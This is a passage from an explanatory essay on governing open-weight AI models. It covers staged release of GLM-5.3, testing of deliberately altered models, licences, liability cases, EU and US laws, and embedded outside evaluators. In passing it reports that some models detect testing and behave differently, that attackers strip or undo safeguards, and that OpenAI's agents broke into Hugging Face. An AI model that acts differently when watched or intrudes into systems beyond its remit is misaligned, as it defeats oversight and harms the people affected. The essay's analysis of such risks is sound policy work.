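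OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was tougher, because its researchers also trained the model to be good at dangerous tasks. This matters because some attackers are much more capable than others. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds, from ordinary users who copy tricks off the internet to groups with as much money and skill as the developer. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for anyone to download, so the overall risk depends on the strongest attacker. Zhang, who studied such tests at Tsinghua University, complains that developers often don't say which attacker they have in mind, and tests that assume different attackers are hard to compare.

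Most of these tests measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one test of practical biology knowledge, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about as well as gpt-oss. Small increases in risk can add up over many releases, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review the total from time to time.

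The tests need expert staff, computing power and a collection of dangerous material, so a small developer may struggle to run them. Some models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A bad result can justify withholding a model, but testers may miss dangers in the time they have, so a good result doesn't prove that the model is safe.

Testing restricts users only if the developer acts on the result. Good testing may even require open models, because researchers learned how shallow many safeguards are by studying the internals of such models.

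### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also control who gets a model first. Thinking Machines suggests starting with trusted defenders, who use the model on the developer's servers to find and fix flaws. Some of them could then retrain it there to build better defences, while vetted safety researchers examine its internals. The public would get monitored access next, and the developer would release the weights last, if at all. Thinking Machines sells hosted retraining, so it has a commercial reason to include that stage.

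This order gives defenders a head start, and the company can still stop if something goes wrong. But for a hospital's purposes the model remains closed until the final stage, and the company chooses who counts as a defender. Thinking Machines also admits that it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage, so a temporary restriction could easily become permanent.

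Developers could compromise by sharing the weights only with approved people, and Özcan and colleagues expect that some future models may need this. But any approved person could copy the file and share it. Meta gave the first Llama's weights to selected researchers in February 2023, and somebody had posted them publicly within about a week.

Licences have a similar weakness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it. Tse and colleagues add that licence restrictions often disappear when people modify a model and upload it again.

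Keeping the most capable version private is the only measure certain to stop people from downloading it. But this is the closed approach, and it leaves people fully dependent on the developer for that version, even if the developer also publishes a weaker model.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai used several of these measures in August 2026. Z.ai says in the framework that vetted security partners first evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Paying customers then got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

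Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and promised the weights in about two weeks. It released them on 25 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian IT company Noze. Noze also reports that the licence lets almost everyone use, change and sell the model freely. But if a company sells access to the model or the ability to retrain it, and takes in more than $10 billion a year together with its affiliates, it must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

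In practice this condition applies to hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A hospital running the model itself doesn't need a review, and neither does a small host. Reviewing only the largest hosts is an odd choice if the aim is to prevent hacking, because they are best able to log requests and catch misuse. The wording would allow Z.ai to use a review to persuade them to add good filters, or to delay companies that would compete with its own paid service.

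The delay was short compared with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners had nearly five months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. The delay may have given Z.ai time to strengthen the model's refusals, but those did not hold up well when Anthropic tested them in September. It also gave security companies a chance to prepare. Axios reports that Z.ai's models had found flaws in Linux and in widely used VMware and Apache software, but Z.ai published its count of these flaws on the day it announced GLM-5.3, so the two weeks of extra testing did not contribute to it.

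The delay did not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai published under a standard licence with no security review. The Batch described Flash's weights as already available while the full model's were still due. Anthropic's researchers later used Flash to build a working exploit for about $20. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

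By then outsiders had also posted quantised (compressed) versions of GLM-5.3 that run on cheaper machines, and one set had 74,544 downloads. People make such copies of every popular model, and they are not evidence that anyone had removed the safeguards. But they show that Z.ai had little time to reconsider the release, because within eight days a recall would have had to reach tens of thousands of people and cover several versions of the file.

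The framework presents this release as an example of good practice, but Z.ai helped write the framework. It doesn't name the security partners, report what they found or mention anything that Z.ai changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai released the weights because the model passed a test or only because the waiting period ended. The process was still better than publishing the weights on the first day, and Z.ai openly said that hacking was the reason for the wait.

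### What the proposals agree on

The three main proposals come from different kinds of organisation. *Open Technical Problems* is by academics and researchers from AISI, Hugging Face and several safety groups. It sets out 16 unsolved problems but does not specify who should enforce anything. *Beyond the Binary* comes from a Brussels think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai is meant for developers.

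All three papers argue that because nobody can recall published weights, most safety work has to happen before release. They support a range of release options between fully closed and fully open. The two from 2026 also recommend filtering the training data, testing a deliberately altered version of the model, releasing in stages, and tracing modified copies afterwards. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), calls careful selection of training data the safeguard currently hardest to remove.

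Some of this agreement comes from the same people. Stephen Casper is the first author of *Open Technical Problems* and a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, and he commented on the framework. Brian Tse and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, who worked on the framework, also helped produce the Singapore document. They may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be.

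The proposals differ most on what a developer has to prove. Özcan and colleagues would allow a model's open release only with credible evidence that its risks can be controlled. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can release the weights of green-zone models, must restrict or phase the release of yellow-zone models, and must suspend the release of red-zone models. Tse and colleagues also think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor how people use it.

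To place a model, developers weigh its abilities, its likely attackers and the conditions of its use against how well society could cope with an attack. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement rather than a formula. Society's ability to cope is hard to assess for a model that anyone in the world can download. The same release reaches a well-run hospital in Shanghai that might install security updates within days and a poorer one elsewhere that runs software nobody has updated for years.

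It is also unclear from the framework how Z.ai would have classified GLM-5.3. Z.ai first held back the weights, which suggests yellow, but two weeks later it published them without restriction, which fits only green. That classification requires the risk to be acceptable even with the safeguards removed.

| Measure | Evidence so far | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Worked on models of 6.9 billion weights; had little effect on gpt-oss | What every copy will not know |
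| Training that resists modification | Attackers have undone leading methods | Which changes to hinder |
| Modular training | Worked on models of up to 5 billion weights that could not yet follow instructions | Who gets the missing part |
| Testing an altered model | OpenAI and Thinking Machines used it before releases | Whether the result is good enough |
| Staged release | Z.ai used it for GLM-5.3, with 753 billion weights | Who gets access first, and for how long |
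| Licence conditions | Z.ai and Moonshot use them on their largest models | Which large companies may sell access |

On the largest models, developers have mostly tried measures that delay access or restrict lawful companies. Measures that would change what an attacker can do with a downloaded copy have worked only on models less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3. Of these, filtering seems the best to try next, at least for biology, because it costs little, lasts longer than the alternatives and applies equally to all users.

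Even a perfect filter would protect people only if other developers used one too, because an attacker needs just one capable model without one. Every measure in the table is voluntary.

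## Does accountability depend on rules and institutions rather than on openness?

A law could turn those voluntary measures into duties and put similar duties on closed developers. Some people therefore think that both camps pay too much attention to how a developer releases its models, and that it matters more whether an outside body can inspect the developer's work, judge it and impose a penalty. For example, a regulator can question and fine a closed developer, while a developer that publishes its weights may be accountable to no outside body.

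The claim that accountability depends on rules and institutions is about who has to answer for damage, which is different from repairing it. A court could fine Moonshot for releasing a dangerous model. That would hold Moonshot accountable in Bovens's sense, but every downloaded copy would still work.

### Four developers and the bodies they faced

Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to change ChatGPT without seeing the model's weights. In March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, explained what it did with the data, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service about four weeks later.

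Open developers can be sued too. London-based Stability AI publishes the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images sued the company in London, and in November 2025 the High Court found a limited infringement of Getty's trademarks because some generated pictures contained its watermark. The court rejected the remaining copyright claim.

DeepSeek avoided this kind of scrutiny. In January 2025 the Italian authority asked how its chatbot used personal data, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the service blocked. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model or use them through another company.

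| Case | Did the developer explain itself? | Could an outside body question and judge it? | What were the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, answerable: OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | Yes, to the data protection authority | Yes | Four weeks without Italian users, and changes to the service |
| Closed, not answerable: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, 2026 | Yes, in public | Anyone could criticise the decision, but nobody could overrule it | Bad publicity |
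| Open, answerable: Stability AI in London, 2025 | Yes, in court | Yes | A finding against it on trademarks |
| Open, not answerable: DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | It denied that the law applied | The authority ruled without its cooperation | A block on the chatbot, but not on the weights |

These four cases show that every combination exists, but not how common each one is. OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users and Stability had an office in London, so each had something to lose. DeepSeek had less to lose in Italy. Openness also mattered there, because the authority's main penalty was to cut off DeepSeek's service, and people with the weights did not need it.

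### Responsibility at each point of control

An open release also involves more organisations, which makes it harder to decide which of them should be held accountable. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026) argues that each should be accountable for the decisions it controlled. Buytaert founded Drupal, free software for running websites, and describes himself as firmly in favour of open weights.

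The developer controls training and testing and decides whether to release the model. A site such as Hugging Face decides which files to check and what to tell people about each file's origin. The company that builds a product decides which data and tools the model can reach, what the product records, and when a person has to approve an action. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

In the case of the hospital letter that left out a penicillin allergy, Moonshot might have to answer for releasing a model without checking whether it drops important facts. The company that built the letter-writing software would answer for letting it send letters that no doctor had read. If the hospital had switched off the software's request for a doctor's approval, the hospital would answer for that.

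Buytaert once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software. He changed his mind because the agency approves a drug for particular uses, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. He now prefers the way governments regulate cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

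Courts have hardly begun to divide responsibility for AI this way. The law firm Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent on whether releasing an open model that later enables a large attack counts as negligence (*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, is close to Buytaert's scheme. It treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into something it sells can still be liable for harm the software causes.

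Buytaert treats blocking a release as an exceptional step. He would allow it only if a government had clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions was yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools? By catastrophic he means mass deaths or comparable damage to whole systems, not fraud or ordinary abuse.
2. Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce the danger, or would people just get the model from another country or another site?

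In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

GLM-5.3, which came out a month later, is a useful test case. It probably made some hacking easier, since the public could not get Mythos Preview, the closed model Anthropic compared it with, but it is doubtful that this amounts to catastrophic harm. The answer to the second question depends on the government. The United States could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing in China, but the Chinese government could have, and nobody had yet published an equally capable model that attackers could use instead.

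The test therefore works best for a government that has authority over the developer of the most dangerous open model. Other governments would usually have to answer no to the second question and let the model circulate, though they could still regulate its hosts and users.

The test also needs evidence before anyone downloads the model. Buytaert makes developers responsible for testing, but they would again be evaluating their own models. A government would need results from someone else to answer the first question with any confidence.

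### Testing every sufficiently capable model

Dario Amodei's proposal would supply those results. In the July post that Anthropic published, he called for mandatory tests before release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend). Less capable models would be exempt, including most of those from start-ups and universities.

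Requiring models to pass a test is fairer to open developers than a ban, because an open model could pass. But a regulator would have to decide what counts as passing. If it tested the model after altering it as an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, an open model could fail at a level of ability that would be acceptable in a closed one.

The Fudan researchers think such rules would suit rich companies, and the Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* agrees. It argues that the real question is who gets to write the rules, and that Amodei's remedies favour whoever already owns the computing power. If a year of outside testing cost a hypothetical $5 million, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 25% for one that takes in $20 million.

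The exemption addresses much of this. Mishcon de Reya, which uses both open and closed models in its own work, calls it the right structure but adds that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. Governments could also pay for the tests. CAISI and AISI already test leading open models at public expense, though usually after release.

The threshold is a harder problem. Regulators often use the amount of computing that went into training, because they can know it before anyone tests the model. A common estimate is

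operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text.

A hypothetical mixture-of-experts model that uses 50 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is just under the 10²⁵ threshold in European law and less than a tenth of California's 10²⁶. An efficient design could therefore keep a capable model below a legal threshold.

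Distillation makes the problem worse because, as Amodei writes, it takes much less computing than training from scratch. A threshold based on computing could therefore miss the Chinese models that worry him most. A threshold based on ability would catch them, but regulators would have to test each model to know whether it crossed the threshold. Giving every widely used model a short screening test, and running the expensive tests only on those that do well, would reduce the cost.

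Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that China's government would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because they would endanger China too.

### What binds developers now

No country has adopted a rule as broad as Amodei's. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties.

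That exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and order a developer to take it off the market.

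Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that requires some commercial users to get separate permission generally does not count as open source, so Kimi K3 would probably not be exempt. Someone who modifies a model usually takes on the developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A hospital that adapts K3 to its letters and a criminal who trains away its refusals would both be far below that threshold.

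California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law has no exemption for open weights, because it counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it.

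Developers still write their own frameworks. A developer that changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but does not need the state's approval. The definition of an incident is also narrow. For example, it includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but nobody was killed or injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers similar companies, requires them to report an incident within 72 hours and sets up an office to supervise them. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns frontier developers, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the objections of the trade group CCIA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

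The main federal arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in which their companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord covers some companies that publish weights, such as Meta and Nvidia, but not Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, which did not sign it.

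The US government's testing programme excludes open-weight models. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the discussions on 4 August. The exemption covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, and American ones, according to Yicai's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models"), which carries a report by China's state news agency.

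All of these reports rely on unnamed sources, and the White House had not published the framework when they appeared. They agree about the exemption, which *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes. But the programme is milder than Kommersant's description of new testing rules suggests, because participation is voluntary even for closed developers.

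| Arrangement | Does it bind? | Which developers does it cover? | How does it treat open models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Mainly those above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same as closed models |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | No general exemption |
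| White House accord | No | The six companies that signed | Covers companies, however they release models |
| White House testing | No | American developers of closed models with leading hacking ability | Leaves them out |

The American tests leave out the models for which a test before release matters most, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

Congress has not filled the gap. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and publish assessments of those from foreign adversaries, including their safeguards against misuse. It would not require anyone to test a model before releasing it. A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, according to its sponsor's press release, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). PolicySoup's bill tracker,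 *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, lists it as still in committee. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Other bills would do more. A House draft from June would have made the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Each violation could have cost $1 million per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. In July the draft's two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers models above 10²⁶ operations.

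One of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting that bill so that it would not override stronger state laws. She may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

Some lawmakers also want a "kill switch" that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). OpenAI could obey an order to turn off Astra, but Moonshot could turn off only its own K3 service, not a copy running on a hospital's computers. A law that required every developer to be able to stop its model everywhere would therefore ban open release, even if it never mentioned open models.

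### Evaluators inside the companies

Fines and audits depend on someone learning what happened inside a company. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model is not enough. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model. Apollo sells monitoring software and tests models for developers, so it gains from demand for such work. But METR's investigation of the break-in supports Apollo's argument, since METR needed records that only OpenAI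 had.

Anthropic has started to keep its promise. METR now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The other evaluators are SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture may still do honest work, but it could lose other income if its relationship with Anthropic went badly.

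OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman's promise.

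Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but other employees may now be more careful about what they say.

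These arrangements meet more of Bovens's conditions than a system card does, because someone outside the company can ask questions and publish a judgement. But the evaluators cannot fine a company or stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Another body could impose the penalty, as can happen with an ombudsman. California forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If METR published evidence that contradicted a company's safety claims, the state attorney general might have a case. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the industry and can demand documents that a company would prefer to keep private.

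Evaluators could work inside Moonshot or Z.ai in the same way. This would still be necessary after the weights are published, because anyone can test the finished model, but the weights do not show which warnings the staff ignored or what the developer's agents did during training.

### Rules against dependence

A hospital can depend on its AI provider's decisions even if the model is perfectly safe. Rules could reduce that dependence without forcing anyone to publish weights, but they cannot give the hospital everything a local copy would.

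Researchers need access that a company cannot withdraw if it dislikes their findings. European law already lets vetted researchers demand data from the largest social media platforms. A similar rule for AI could let approved researchers test a closed model without its filters and record its internal activations on the developer's servers. The developer would keep the weights, and outsiders could do some of the work that now requires an open model. But a public body would have to decide which researchers qualify, because a developer could turn away those likely to criticize it.

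Requiring notice before withdrawal is simpler. OpenAI's customers had six months' warning about GPT-5, Cursor had eleven weeks and Fable's users had none. A law could set a minimum notice period for withdrawals made for commercial reasons, with an exception for urgent dangers. The June suspension would probably have fallen under that exception. To protect customers in such a case, the law would have to bind the government as well, for example by requiring it to give written reasons and allow a quick appeal.

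Portability means customers can take their work to a competitor. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers switch and export their data, and from 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. Such a rule could help a hospital recover the thousands of corrections its doctors had made in an agent's software. It would be less useful if the hospital had trained a version of GPT-5 further, because the hospital could take its training examples elsewhere but OpenAI would keep the model.

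Public computing is one way to reduce dependence on companies that own chips. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The House Science Committee has approved the CREATE AI Act, which would give American researchers access to shared computers and data. These projects could let universities study large models or train fully open ones. But unless the projects are enormous, they will not let a university compete with a company that has 100,000 processors.

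Governments could also pay for open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that the US government promise a fixed sum to any American developer whose open model meets set standards for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. The programme would give developers a reason to make safety measures work, but officials would have a large say in what counts as a good open model.

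The leading developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if they promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A hospital could then plan around the next release instead of hoping that there will be one. But companies allowed to cooperate on security may find it easier to cooperate on prices too.

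In both proposals, openness would come from a rule, which is a good reason not to treat institutions and open release as rivals. A regulator could require that a hospital have a local copy of a model and that someone test the model first.

### What rules cannot reach

A government can punish the developer of a dangerous open model and order hosting sites to delete it, but it cannot recall the copies that people have saved. Under Buytaert's scheme, users are responsible for deliberate misuse, but that does little for a hospital if the police never learn who used a model to attack it. This is a reason to expect more from the people the authorities can find, especially the developer before release and the hosts afterwards.

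Foreign developers pose a different problem, because some government usually does have power over them. China could require Moonshot and Z.ai to test their models, and the EU can fine them if they do business there. The United States has less direct influence, so Amodei would instead limit Chinese developers' access to the advanced chips they need to train stronger models. Mishcon de Reya agrees that controls on computing are easier to enforce than controls on software, since chips are finite and traceable.

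The recent record of chip controls is not encouraging. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it later halted shipments of the main chip involved. Until November, the department had not addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Even strict controls would mostly affect the training of new models. A gang can run Kimi K3 on a single large server, and many criminals could rent or steal access to one.

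Closed models have a different weakness, which is that outsiders can inspect them only if the owner cooperates or a government forces the owner to. A court can order OpenAI to hand over records, but it has to know there is something to ask for, and OpenAI's staff know far more about the system than any judge.

A regulator that demands answers from developers can also act without giving detailed reasons, as the Commerce Department did in June. A hospital in Kenya had no say in how that department was run and could not appeal its decision, but a local model would have kept working there. People who trust their regulators will value this protection less, but the hospital may have to trust regulators in a country where it has no rights.

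Accountability for releasing a model therefore does depend on institutions rather than on openness, because both open and closed developers can be made to answer for a release. But openness limits what governments can do afterwards. Until Z.ai publishes a model, China's government can do everything to Z.ai that the American government can do to OpenAI. After publication, governments can still punish the developer, regulate the large hosts and help hospitals defend themselves, but they cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. With a closed model, governments have more time to act, and the main obstacles are missing laws, weak evidence and a lack of political will.
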